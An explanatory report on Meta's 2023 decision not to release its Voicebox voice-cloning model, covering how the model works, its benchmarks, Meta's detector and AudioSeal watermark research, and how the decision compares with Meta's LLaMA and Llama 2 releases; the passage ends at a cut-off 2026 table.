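# Meta's 2023 decision not to release its Voicebox speech model

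## What Voicebox could do and what Meta withheld

Voicebox is an artificial intelligence model that generates speech. Given a few seconds of a person's recorded voice, it can read new text aloud in a similar voice. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023 and said then that it would not release the model. Eleven researchers built it at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's research laboratory, which publishes its papers and often the accompanying models.

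Meta briefly explained the decision in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), a post on its AI blog. It wrote that "we are not making the Voicebox model or code publicly available at this time" and cited "the potential risks of misuse". Meta withheld the code and the weights but shared audio samples and a research paper, which describes a classifier that distinguishes Voicebox's output from recorded speech.

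The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts until the network does its job. Anyone who has the weights and code to run them has the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A model has open weights if anybody can download them, whatever the licence says, though news reports often call such models "open source". Meta had a reputation for sharing its AI work. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted the Voicebox decision with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and with the LLaMA language models, which Meta had released to researchers in February 2023.

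The capability at issue was voice cloning, or generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of them. Older systems needed a lot of recorded material for each new voice. Voicebox needs only one short sample to read a text in a voice that was never in its training data, which researchers call zero-shot text-to-speech.

### How the model works

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes a speech model trained on a single task, called infilling. The researchers hid part of a recording of someone reading aloud, and the model had to regenerate it from the remaining sound and the full transcript. They hid the whole recording in 30% of training examples and 70 to 100% of it in the rest. The recordings had no labels for speaker, mood or background noise, so the model had to infer these from the remaining sound. Because they did not need labels, the researchers could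 use a great deal of ordinary audio. They trained an English model on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a multilingual one on 50,000 hours in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese.

Voicebox works on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound frequencies over time. Each second of audio becomes 100 frames of 80 numbers each. The transcript becomes a string of phones, the units of pronunciation, and a small duration model predicts how many frames each phone should last, so that text and sound line up frame by frame. The audio model, which has 330 million parameters, then generates the spectrogram, and a separate vocoder turns it into sound.

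There are many acceptable ways to speak a missing sentence. Earlier infilling models mostly assumed one right answer, and Le and colleagues note that this is realistic only for very short gaps. Their own method, flow matching, instead teaches the network a path from random noise to a plausible spectrogram. Take a real spectrogram $x$ and a block of random noise $x_0$ of the same size. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the point

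$$x_t = (1-(1-\sigma_{\min})t)\,x_0 + t\,x$$

lies on a straight line between them. At $t=0$ it is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the recording, apart from a trace of noise whose size is the tiny constant $\sigma_{\min}$. A point travelling along this line has the constant velocity $u_t(x_t \mid x) = x-(1-\sigma_{\min})x_0$, which is very nearly the recording minus the noise. The network's task is to guess that velocity without seeing the hidden part of $x$. Its training loss is

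$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,m,\,q(x,z),\,p_0(x_0)}\left\| m\odot\big(u_t(x_t\mid x)-v_t(x_t,x_{ctx},z;\theta)\big)\right\|^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the network's prediction, which depends on the partly noisy spectrogram $x_t$, the surrounding sound $x_{ctx}$ (the recording with the hidden frames set to zero), and $z$, which gives the phone for every frame. The mask $m$ is 1 on hidden frames and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only errors on hidden frames count. The double bars with the exponent give the squared size of the error. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random values of $t$, random masks, recordings with their phones drawn from the training data $q$, and noise drawn from a simple distribution $p_0$, such as the normal distribution. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, which Meta withheld, to make this average small.

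To generate speech, the software starts from fresh noise, uses the network to compute a velocity, moves a small step in that direction and repeats until $t$ reaches 1. Straight paths reduce the computation this takes. In a scaled-down comparison, Le and colleagues ran the network only four times per clip. Their method produced speech with a word error rate of 2.4%, against 11.5% when they replaced the straight path with the curved one that diffusion models follow.

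To clone a voice with Voicebox, a user supplies a sample of the voice with its transcript, adds the new text after the transcript, and presents the two as one recording whose second part is missing. The duration model sets the timing of the missing part, and the audio model fills it in. The hidden part of each training recording matched the sound around it, so the new speech comes out in the voice of the sample, even though the training task was not about imitation. The new speech also takes on the sample's background noise and manner of speaking, as Meta pointed out on its *Voicebox* demo page.

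The same method handles the other uses Meta advertised. If a dog barks over a sentence, the user marks the spoiled section and the model regenerates it. To fix misspoken words, the user edits the transcript and the model regenerates that part of the speech. One sample on the demo page replaces "occasions of common and constant recurrence" with "rare and unpredictable circumstances" and leaves the rest of the clip unchanged. Meta presented this as a convenience for people who edit audio, but it would work just as well for changing what somebody said in a genuine recording. Because the same weights perform noise removal and voice cloning, Meta could hardly have released the first capability without the second.

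The paper gives the number of layers, the batch size, the learning rate, the number of training updates and the changes the team made to an existing vocoder, but it doesn't name the audiobooks. When reporters asked, a Meta spokesperson said that the audiobooks were in the public domain and declined to say where the company had downloaded them, according to Gizmodo's *Meta to Help People Craft More Zuck Deepfakes With 'Voicebox' AI*. Meta withheld the finished tool, but most of the knowledge needed to build one was public from the first day, and a well-equipped laboratory could probably have used the paper to attempt its own model.

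### How well it worked

Le and colleagues compared Voicebox mainly with VALL-E, a voice-cloning model from Microsoft, also unreleased. They took clips of 4 to 10 seconds from a standard collection of read English speech. For each one, they gave the model three seconds of the same speaker from a different clip and had it speak the words of the original clip. A speech recogniser then transcribed the result, and the word error rate measures how much that transcript differs from the intended text. To measure voice similarity, another network turned each clip into a list of numbers describing the speaker's voice, and the score is higher the closer two lists are. Human listeners also rated some of the systems from 1 to 5.

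| | Word error rate | Similarity to original sample | Similarity to resynthesised sample | Listeners: quality | Listeners: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2% | 0.754 | – | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| YourTTS (older cloning model) | 7.7% | 0.337 | – | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | – | 0.580 | – | – |
| Voicebox | 1.9% | 0.662 | 0.681 | 3.78 | 3.71 |

A speech recogniser made slightly fewer errors transcribing Voicebox's speech than transcribing recordings of real people, but Le and colleagues caution that a lower error rate does not necessarily mean better speech. Listeners preferred the real recordings by a modest margin. They did not hear VALL-E, because Meta's researchers had no access to it.

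The similarity figures in Meta's blog post, 0.681 for Voicebox and 0.580 for VALL-E, also need a caveat. They compare the generated speech with the sample after a vocoder has rebuilt it, and Meta's researchers warn in the paper that such scores are not comparable between models with different vocoders, as these two have. In another test, each model continued a clip from its first three seconds, and the result was compared with the original audio. Voicebox scored 0.593 and VALL-E 0.452, a figure Meta's team got from VALL-E's developers. Voicebox's lead is larger on this sounder measure.

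Meta's claim about speed is weaker. It described Voicebox as up to 20 times faster than VALL-E, which is true at the fastest setting, where the software runs the network only twice. Voicebox then took about 0.31 seconds to generate ten seconds of audio, against 6.2 seconds for VALL-E. (Le and colleagues timed their own version of VALL-E, which was faster than the original's ten seconds, so they did not exaggerate the gap by using a slow baseline.) Voicebox's best similarity scores, however, came at slower settings. At 64 runs it was 4% slower than VALL-E. The paper's tests used 32 runs by default, and Le and colleagues note in the conference version that guidance, an optional technique that sharpens the output, doubles the running time. With guidance, 32 runs would therefore have taken about as long as VALL-E.

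A smaller difference between the blog post and the paper is the length of the audio sample. Meta told the public that two seconds were enough, while the main tests used three. The two-second figure may come from an experiment with samples of different lengths, in which Voicebox needed roughly two thirds as much audio as VALL-E to reach the same similarity to the original voice. Similarity rose quickly as the sample grew and then levelled off. On those results, two seconds would produce a clone about as close as VALL-E's from three, but somewhat less close than Voicebox's best.

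Voicebox could also reproduce a voice in another language, for example by using a French sample to generate Polish speech. Averaged over the language pairs that both models supported, Voicebox's error rate was 5.2%, compared with 10.9% for YourTTS. It did worse when the sample was in English and the text was not, and longer English samples raised the error rate further. Le and colleagues suspect this is because over 90% of the training data was in English, even for the multilingual model.

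Meta's researchers acknowledge other limits. The model learned from people reading books, and it may not transfer well to conversation, with its laughter and "um-hmm". Gizmodo's reporter thought the voices in Zuckerberg's launch video sounded like somebody reading a bedtime story. Users cannot take the voice from one sample and the emotion from another. The software that converts text to phones (individual speech sounds) looks at one word at a time, so it mispronounces words whose sound depends on their neighbours, as happens in French. Of these limits, the restriction to read speech is the one that matters for misuse. It would have hampered a live telephone scam more than a forged statement or voice message, where a reading voice is less out of place.

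### Meta's wording and the headlines

Meta never said which misuse it feared. Its blog post mentions only "misuse and unintended harm". The paper is slightly more specific, with a sentence on the risks of a model that can speak "in the style of arbitrary people", but its ethical statement is about the detector and doesn't mention the decision to withhold the model. The paper discusses other harms in more detail. It explains how a model trained on too few accents would serve some speakers badly, and how it could come to associate an ethnic group with poor sound quality. The acknowledgements thank colleagues for reviews and for discussing "responsible AI studies", but don't say what either involved.

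Meta also published a version for the general public in its newsroom, *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). It covers virtual assistants, video game characters and messages read to visually impaired people in their friends' voices. The post doesn't mention misuse or Meta's decision not to release the model, and it ends by saying that Meta looks forward to seeing other researchers build on the work.

Headline writers were blunter. The Verge ran a short item on 17 June, which survives in a copy as techyes' *Meta says its new speech-generating AI model is too dangerous*. TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release* and Laptop Mag's *You can't use Meta's Voicebox AI* gave the same verdict, while The Independent's *Meta reveals new 'Voicebox' AI that is too risky to release* used a milder word in its headline. Meta's blog post never uses the word "dangerous",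 so the two headlines that begin "Meta says" attribute to the company a judgement it had not published. Other reports were calmer. Engadget's *Meta's Voicebox AI is a Dall-E for text-to-speech* reported that Meta would not share the software "for the time being", which is close to the company's own phrase, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Voicebox, a generative AI model for speech* (2023) listed what was and was not available.

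Reporters also suggested specific harms. The Independent observed that Meta had named none, and mentioned copying voices without consent, fake videos of news events, and scam calls in which the caller poses as someone else. The Stack raised the possibility of fraud against companies, in which a chief executive's cloned voice instructs an employee. TechRadar's writer suggested fake revenge porn and forged speech by a political leader, which could "quite literally start a war". Gizmodo noted that people had already used similar programs to harass voice actors. The reporters' guesses are sensible, except perhaps the one about war, but nothing Meta published shows which of these harms, if any, influenced its decision.

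Gizmodo also raised the possibility that Meta was saving a potentially lucrative model for a later business. Meta's statement neither supports this nor rules it out. The phrase "at this time" allowed for a later release of any kind, and TechRadar's writer doubted that Meta would "sit on Voicebox for too long", given what shareholders would want. Meta announced a successor, Audiobox, that November and put up a public demo in December, but had taken the demo down by February 2026. In late 2026, Meta's publication page for the Voicebox paper still offered only the paper and a link to its demo, with no code or weights.

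## The detector and watermark Meta built

The only safeguard Meta published for Voicebox was the classifier, or detector, described in the paper. Le and colleagues call it "highly effective" and write that it can accurately distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Their results support this for one kind of comparison but much less well for another.

### The Voicebox classifier

The detector is a small convolutional network, which slides pattern-matching filters over the spectrogram. It has six blocks, each with one filter that runs along the time axis and one along the frequency axis, and it reduces their output to a single score. To score a whole clip, the software averages the scores of short windows that start a quarter of a second apart.

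The researchers trained the detector on genuine speech from a 100-hour portion of the English audiobooks and on fakes made from those recordings. To make each fake, they hid 90%, 50% or 30% of the phones (individual speech sounds) in a recording and had Voicebox fill the gap, so every fake kept some of the original speech. They tested the detector on 2,703 recordings from a standard collection, with one fake for each genuine clip at each of the three levels.

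In the first test, the detector had to separate untouched recordings from Voicebox's output, and it made no mistakes at any level. Le and colleagues attribute this mostly to the vocoder, because a classifier can just as easily tell an original recording from the same recording passed through the vocoder. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector can recognise the vocoder's traces, but not that it can recognise a cloned voice.

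In the second test, the researchers removed that clue by turning the genuine recordings into spectrograms and back into sound with the same vocoder, so both the genuine and generated recordings carried its traces.

| Share of speech regenerated | Accuracy | Fakes caught (recall) | Implied false-alarm rate | Flagged clips that are fake, if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% | 94.2% | 12.8% | 7% |
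| 50% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 21.3% | 4% |
| 30% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 27.2% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published scores. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, accuracy $A$ is the average of the recall $R$ and the share of genuine clips that the detector correctly passes, which is $1-F$ if $F$ is the false-alarm rate. At 90% regenerated, this gives

$$F = 1 + R - 2A = 1 + 0.942 - 1.814 = 0.128$$

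If a platform checked 10,000 clips, of which 100 were fake, the detector would catch 94 of the fakes but also flag about 1,267 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only about 7% of the flagged clips would be fake. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, a 2024 paper by San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, reprinted these scores with a false-alarm rate of 11.2%. That rate is inconsistent with the accuracy and recall, and it would only raise the share of flagged clips that are fake to 8%.

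This arithmetic applies to the harder test, which is artificial because people don't normally run genuine recordings through Voicebox's vocoder before posting them. With the first test's scores, there would be no false alarms. But the harder test may be becoming more realistic, because some newer audio compression also rebuilds sound with a neural network, and genuine speech compressed this way could plausibly carry similar traces.

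The detector did worse when Voicebox regenerated less of the clip. Le and colleagues attribute this to their simple averaging, since most windows in a lightly edited clip contain no generated speech. San Roman and colleagues suggest instead that Voicebox's output gets better when it has more genuine sound to work from. Averaging can't explain all the errors, because the detector still misjudged about 9% of clips in the 90% condition, where nearly every window of a fake contained generated speech. The detector was weakest on small edits, the use that most resembles forgery. Somebody who changes two words in a one-minute statement regenerates far less than 30% of it.

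The paper also tests the detector only on Voicebox's own output, and only on clean audio. San Roman and colleagues point out that such classifiers tend to do badly on compressed, noisy or slowed recordings. The perfect score is most meaningful if Meta keeps Voicebox on its own computers, because anyone with the model's weights could have replaced the vocoder, a separate component, and that would probably have changed the traces the detector relied on.

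### Audiobox and its access terms

Le and colleagues had planned to try "artificial fingerprints", signals built into generated speech to make it easy to detect. Five months later, Meta did something close to this with Voicebox's successor, Audiobox, which it announced in a blog post on 30 November 2023 (Meta's *Audiobox*, 2023). Audiobox generates sound effects as well as speech, and users can describe in words how a cloned voice should sound, for example "speaks sadly and slowly". In Meta's own tests, it was over 30% better than Voicebox at matching a range of speaking styles.

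Meta nevertheless let the public use it through an interactive demo, which went up on 11 December. Visitors could record about a sentence of their own speech and type text for the cloned voice to read. A VentureBeat reporter tried this and found the result "eerily similar", though not identical. The model was stronger at voice cloning than the one Meta had withheld in June, but the public could use it only on Meta's servers, where the company could set conditions and switch it off.

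One of these conditions dealt directly with impersonation. To add a voice, a visitor had to read aloud a prompt that changed at short intervals, so an old recording of somebody else would not contain the right words. Meta wrote that this made it "extremely difficult" to add another person's voice from a recording, but gave no measurements. An impostor could have beaten the check by using another program to read the prompt in the victim's voice, but the check was still sensible, because anyone with such a program would hardly have needed Audiobox. It could not have protected a downloadable model, because anyone running the model on their own computer could have removed the check.

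The demo's terms prohibited commercial use and any use by people in Illinois or Texas. VentureBeat attributed the exclusion of those two states to their laws against the kind of voice collection the demo involved.

Meta offered Audiobox under a research-only licence to a "hand-selected" group with a record in speech research. In its call for proposals, the *Audiobox Responsible Generation Grant*, Meta offered academic groups and research laboratories the models, the relevant code and up to $50,000. Proposals were due by 9 February 2024. The public demo had closed by February 2026, and Meta gave no reason in the note it added to its post.

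All Audiobox output carried a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can detect. In *Audiobox*, Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an existing Meta system, Seamless Watermark, on the model's output. They used both unaltered clips and clips altered in eleven ways, such as filtering them, adding noise or echo, and slowing them down. The watermark detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of unmarked clips and missed at most 0.3% of marked ones. In the example of 10,000 clips with 100 fakes, about nine in ten flagged clips would then be fake, compared with 7% for the Voicebox classifier on its harder test. This assumes that all the fakes come from Audiobox, because the detector cannot identify speech from a tool that adds no watermark.

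Meta said publicly that it had tested the method against "a broad range of attacks" and that bad actors would find it extremely hard to evade. The attacks listed in the paper are milder than this suggests. They are ordinary audio edits, and none involves compression such as MP3.

### How AudioSeal works

Meta described a more developed watermark, AudioSeal, in January 2024. San Roman and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Seamless system, wrote that classifiers like Voicebox's are "prone to fail" because the differences they look for between real and generated speech shrink as speech models improve. A watermark doesn't depend on those differences, because the developer adds a detectable signal to the audio.

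AudioSeal consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator takes a recording $s$ and produces a faint sound $\delta$ of the same length. The watermarked version is the sum of the two, $s_w = s + \delta$. The detector estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each of the 16,000 audio samples in a second.

During training, the software removes the watermark from random stretches of the clip, by restoring the original sound or inserting silence or a different recording. It then applies an edit such as a filter, noise, a change of speed or MP3 compression, and it picks more often the edits that the detector handles badly. The detector has to mark the right samples anyway. Its loss is

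$$\mathcal{L}_{loc} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[y_t\log D(s')_t + (1-y_t)\log\big(1-D(s')_t\big)\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the clip that the detector receives, $T$ is the number of samples, $D(s')_t$ is the detector's estimate for sample $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 where the watermark is present and 0 elsewhere. A confident wrong answer costs the most. Both networks learn from this loss, so the generator learns to make signals that the detector can find.

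Other losses keep the watermark inaudible. The most interesting one exploits auditory masking, the ear's inability to hear a quiet sound under a louder one at the same time and pitch. The software divides both the speech and the watermark into frequency bands $b$ and short time windows $w$, and measures how loud the watermark is relative to the speech in each:

$$l_b^w = \text{Loudness}(\delta_b^w) - \text{Loudness}(s_b^w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{loud} = \sum_{b,w}\text{softmax}(l)_b^w\; l_b^w$$

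The softmax gives most of the weight to the parts of the audio where the watermark stands out most, so training mainly makes it quieter there rather than where it is already inaudible. Listeners rated the watermarked clips 77 out of 100 on average, against 80 for the originals.

The software averages the detector's estimates and flags a clip as watermarked if the average exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies the version of the model that made the clip, but this is less reliable than detecting the watermark. With 10,000 possible versions, AudioSeal identified the correct one for 56.4% of clips, averaged over a range of edits.

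San Roman and colleagues ran AudioSeal on Voicebox's output and repeated both of the earlier tests. It made no errors, whatever share of the speech was regenerated. The comparison with the classifier favors AudioSeal a little, because watermarking requires marking the fakes beforehand. The researchers then edited 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unmarked clips in various ways, and accuracy averaged 96%. It was 100% after MP3 compression, 98% after EnCodec (Meta's own neural compression program) and 91% after white noise. It fell to 61% when a filter removed everything below 1,500 hertz, which also badly damages the speech. These figures are somewhat higher than a platform could expect, because the researchers chose the best threshold separately for each edit, and a platform wouldn't know which edit a clip had been through.

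AudioSeal could also locate generated passages within a longer recording, which the Voicebox classifier struggled to do. When one second in ten carried the watermark, the paper's main text gives the overlap between the marked and detected stretches as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an appendix gives it as 0.80.

Deliberate attacks could fool the detector. With access to it, the researchers could compute a faint noise that raised detection errors by around 80% while the audio still sounded good. Attackers without access had to degrade the sound much more. San Roman and colleagues conclude that a company can publish the training code but should keep its detector's weights private.

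AudioSeal also has a simpler weakness that attack experiments don't reveal, which is that people who run the speech model themselves can skip the watermark. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) classes AudioSeal as "post-hoc", meaning that it marks audio after another model has generated it. A company that runs the speech model on its own servers can make sure this step always happens, but it can't if it publishes the weights. AudioSeal could therefore make a hosted Voicebox safer, but it could do little to make a downloadable one safer.

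### What outside researchers found

In May 2025, Özer, Choi and colleagues at Sony published a broader comparison, *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*. They tested AudioSeal and three other watermarks against 20 kinds of distortion, on speech, music and environmental sounds. Anyone can download the trained copy of AudioSeal they used, including its detector, so an attacker could have had that detector too. They measured whether software could still read the hidden message, which is harder than detecting that a watermark is there.

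AudioSeal's message usually survived ordinary compression and noise, but it never survived polarity inversion, which flips the waveform upside down and is normally inaudible. After the Sony team retrained AudioSeal with the new distortions, the message survived in 72% of the polarity-inverted clips. Even after retraining, the software recovered no complete message from clips compressed with the Descript Audio Codec, a neural compression program.

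Özer and colleagues think this problem is fundamental. A neural codec compresses sound into very little data by discarding what people can't hear, then reconstructs the sound. A watermark has to be hidden in that same inaudible part. The researchers expect codecs to defeat watermarks if both technologies keep improving.

Two papers from late 2026 tested whether detectors could still find watermarks after audio compression. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detector found every watermark after MP3 and AAC compression. It found between 55% and 91% after the Descript codec, depending on how much detail the codec kept, and none after another codec, TiCodec. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, used 1,000 speech clips and compared detectors with each set to a 1% false-alarm rate on unmarked audio. The table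 compares AudioSeal with that paper's new watermark, whose training included two of the codecs, Mimi and SNAC.

| Treatment of the clip | AudioSeal found | New watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 100% | 96.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 62.7% | 97.9% |
| Descript Audio Codec | 100% | 98.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| Mimi | 1.3% | 83.6% |
| SNAC | 1.0% | 80.0% |
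| NanoCodec | 0.9% | 77.2% |
| Three codecs in a row | 1.8% | 21.9% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, random guessing would give a detection rate of about 1%. Passing audio through the Mimi, SNAC or NanoCodec codec effectively removed AudioSeal's watermark. The new watermark held up better but mostly failed after three codecs in a row, which takes an attacker little extra work.

Both 2026 papers promote a rival watermark, so their authors had some reason to look for AudioSeal's weak points. The two papers and Sony also report different results for the Descript codec, probably because they used different settings and measures. The overall pattern is still credible, since all three groups found that AudioSeal withstands conventional compression but fails against at least one neural codec.

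### Pineau's remarks in 2024

Joëlle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, had been cautious about watermarking before any of these outside tests. In Computer Weekly's 2024 *Executive interview*, she said a company should open a model when safeguards keep it from causing undue risk. FAIR had held back the image generator in Chameleon, a model for text and images, on those grounds. It had also published its work on a voice synthesis model without releasing the model, which she said could mimic a person from a few seconds of recording "to the point that it is misleading".

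Computer Weekly paraphrased Pineau as saying that no existing authentication tool could tell such a generated voice from a genuine recording, and that watermarking was not quite mature enough for Meta's researchers to feel safe releasing the model. The article doesn't name the model. Voicebox fits the description well, but Pineau may have meant Audiobox, which Meta had also described in a paper and kept from general download.

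Taken literally, this contradicts the 2023 paper, in which Meta's researchers reported a classifier that could "accurately distinguish between real and synthetic speech". The two statements are compatible if the paper's claim covers only clean clips from Voicebox, and Pineau meant a tool that would work on any cloned voice, whichever program made it and however the file had since been altered. The test results favour this reading. It also better explains Meta's decision, because a detector that worked outside the laboratory would have been an argument for releasing Voicebox.

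Pineau said the release of a voice model depends on the state of detection tools, which is more specific than anything Meta published in June 2023. Better watermarks alone could not meet that condition for a model with open weights, as long as users can switch the watermark off.

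## The models Meta released while it held Voicebox back

Meta released two generations of its language models in 2023, the second on much looser terms than the first, and announced Voicebox in between. It did not make either release depend on how well detection tools worked.

### LLaMA and the senators' letter

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the first generation of LLaMA models on 24 February, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a non-commercial licence. Meta said this was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It acknowledged that the model could produce biased, toxic or false text, but treated this as a reason to share it, because researchers needed access to large language models to work on their faults.

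Within days, anyone could download the full model from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg and asked him to explain. They accepted that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, but called the leak predictable and wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" beforehand.

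In one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to write a note from somebody's son who needs money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA wrote it. A voice-cloning model such as Voicebox could read the same note aloud in the son's voice.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered keeping a model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there, and whether it had any policy for withholding models from the public, based for example on what a model can do or how many parameters it has. They wanted answers by 15 June, and Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June. Nothing Meta published connects the two events, though the timing is suggestive. Meta had almost certainly finished the research before the letter arrived, but it could have decided whether to release the model afterward.

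VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Later that month, VentureBeat wrote that Meta was reportedly preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

The leak may help explain why Meta didn't offer Voicebox even to approved researchers in June. Meta had just seen gated access fail, and a leaked voice model would have been as impossible to recall as LLaMA. If so, Meta changed its approach a few months later, when it offered Audiobox to selected research groups.

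In the same month that it announced Voicebox, Meta released MusicGen, a model that generates music from a written description, and published the weights. Its caution therefore did not extend to all generated audio. A generated tune doesn't make someone appear to say something they never said, the way generated speech can.

### Llama 2 and Clegg's defence of it

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, a month after it announced Voicebox. The previous Llama model had been restricted but leaked, and Meta responded by dropping most of the restrictions on its successor. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* reported that anyone could use Llama 2 commercially for free if they agreed to an acceptable use policy. Axios doubted that Meta could enforce the policy, partly because the model could run on people's own devices.

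Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the release of Llama 2 in several interviews. He told Axios that testers had asked the model for sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and found only "very marginal" problems, which Meta could easily fix. He conceded that "you can't predict or litigate for all downstream uses", but said Llama 2 was not among the highly capable "frontier models" that worried people. Meta also planned to submit it to hackers at the DefCon conference that August.

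Dame Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired a review of AI for the British government, said that nobody could regulate such a model and compared releasing it to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg answered her on BBC radio on 19 July, in an interview that The Irish Times reported in *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*. He called the comparison "complete hyperbole" and said that the models Meta was releasing openly were "in many ways" quite stupid. He added that 350 people had stress-tested them for several months, and that Llama 2 was safer than any other language model available on the internet.

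Clegg was right that the bomb comparison was far-fetched for a text model of 2023. But he didn't answer Hall's other point, that nobody can control a model after its weights are public, and he more or less conceded it in his remark to Axios about downstream uses. He also argued that companies were not at a "T-junction" where they could still choose whether AI would be open, because others were releasing models all the time. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. The same argument could have supported releasing Voicebox if similar voice-cloning tools were already easy to get.

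Clegg strongly favoured releasing models, but not in every case. He told Axios that Meta doesn't open its models automatically, and the week before he had written that safety sometimes requires keeping a model closed. Voicebox was the obvious recent example. In a Financial Times article summarised in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, he called openness "the best antidote" to fears about AI and said that more advanced systems might need a different response if they ever became plausible.

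In a story based on another interview, the American public-radio network NPR reported that Meta had "scrapped last month a plan to release an open-source version of Voicebox" because people could use it to deceive (*Meta leans on 'wisdom of crowds' in AI model release*, published by WUSF). This claim is hard to support. NPR named no source for it. In its June announcement, Meta said only that it was not releasing the model "at this time", and neither Clegg in these interviews nor Pineau in 2024 mentioned an abandoned plan. Meta has not confirmed that such a plan existed, and NPR's reporters may have assumed one because Meta released so much else.

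### Whether Meta was consistent

The best case for Meta is that deception is only one of a language model's thousands of uses, while Voicebox's distinctive ability was to sound like a particular person. Most people can also write a fraudulent letter unaided, but very few can imitate a stranger's voice. Parents also have more reason to believe a voice that sounds like their son's than a letter that claims to be from him.

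Meta's usual practice also suggests that its concern about misuse was genuine. In *Building Connections Through Open Research*, an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast interview, Pineau said that Meta often opens its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, because opening those would expose the company to "undue attacks". Voicebox was a research model, so Meta would normally have been inclined to share it. Pineau also said that the strength of Meta's products comes from the people who use them and not from "a secret sauce about AI". If Meta's managers believed this, they had little commercial reason to hide Voicebox, which counts somewhat against Gizmodo's suspicion that they were saving it for a later business.

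The senators' example supports the case against Meta. LLaMA could write the son's letter, and it could presumably write thousands of versions and answer the parents' replies. The senators noted that people were already using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. This kind of fraud depends on the number of messages as well as on how convincing each one is, and a text model may be more useful than a speech model for producing them in large numbers.

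Meta had not published a rule for deciding which models to release. The senators had asked for one ten days before the Voicebox announcement, but the announcement gave no criteria. The parameter limit they suggested wouldn't have worked, because Voicebox had 330 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the smallest LLaMA. A rule based on what a model can do might have worked, but Meta would have had to say which abilities it considered too dangerous to release and which safeguards would change its mind. Pineau said some of this in 2024. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta was applying a policy or judging each model separately.

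Meta also gave up little by withholding Voicebox. Llama 2 was important to the company, and Axios described its purpose as catching up with the popularity of ChatGPT. Clegg told WUSF's listeners that "we're not a charity" and that he expected outside developers to produce improvements Meta could put into its own products. He called the release a marriage of "open innovation and self-interest". Voicebox had no comparable role, and Meta could get publicity from the paper and samples without releasing the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what Meta would have done if caution had meant giving up more.

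The distinction between voice and text seems sound, at least for impersonation. Meta's process is harder to defend. In the same NPR interview, Clegg said industry alone shouldn't decide whether to open superintelligent models, and governments should judge whether doing so was safe. But Meta decided by itself whether to open its 2023 models, including Voicebox, and explained very little.

### Chameleon and other withheld models

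Meta also held back Chameleon's image generator in 2024. FAIR had trained versions of Chameleon with up to about 30 billion parameters. Pineau told Computer Weekly that the decision followed a risk analysis and that "we felt the safety measures are not mature enough".

Meta restricted Chameleon less than Voicebox. It could hold back one kind of output from Chameleon and release the rest, which it could not do with Voicebox, so researchers could still download Chameleon and study how it handled text and pictures together.

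Audiobox is a third example. All three cases involve voices or pictures that people could mistake for recordings of something real. Meta did release models that generate text and music, which are less likely to serve as false evidence of what a person said or did. Meta never stated a rule based on this difference, and three cases are too few to establish one, but such a rule fits its decisions better than one based on how powerful a model is.

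Meta probably didn't withhold models like Voicebox often. By July 2023, it had more than 600 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, according to Axios. That total isn't enough to calculate how often Meta withheld models, because a company can decide against releasing a model without announcing that it exists. Voicebox is known only because Meta chose to publish the research.

### Meta's policy from 2024 to 2026

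Zuckerberg's public support for open models was strongest in 2024. In a blog post that year, quoted by Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and argued that it would prevent power from being concentrated in a few companies. A year later, in a letter reproduced by VentureBeat, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

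The 2025 letter gave safety as the reason for caution, but Meta was also changing its business. It hired a new research team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began to favour proprietary models it could charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. The team's models are called Muse, and Meta has made some open and kept others closed.

| 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms or plans at launch |
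|---|---|---|---|
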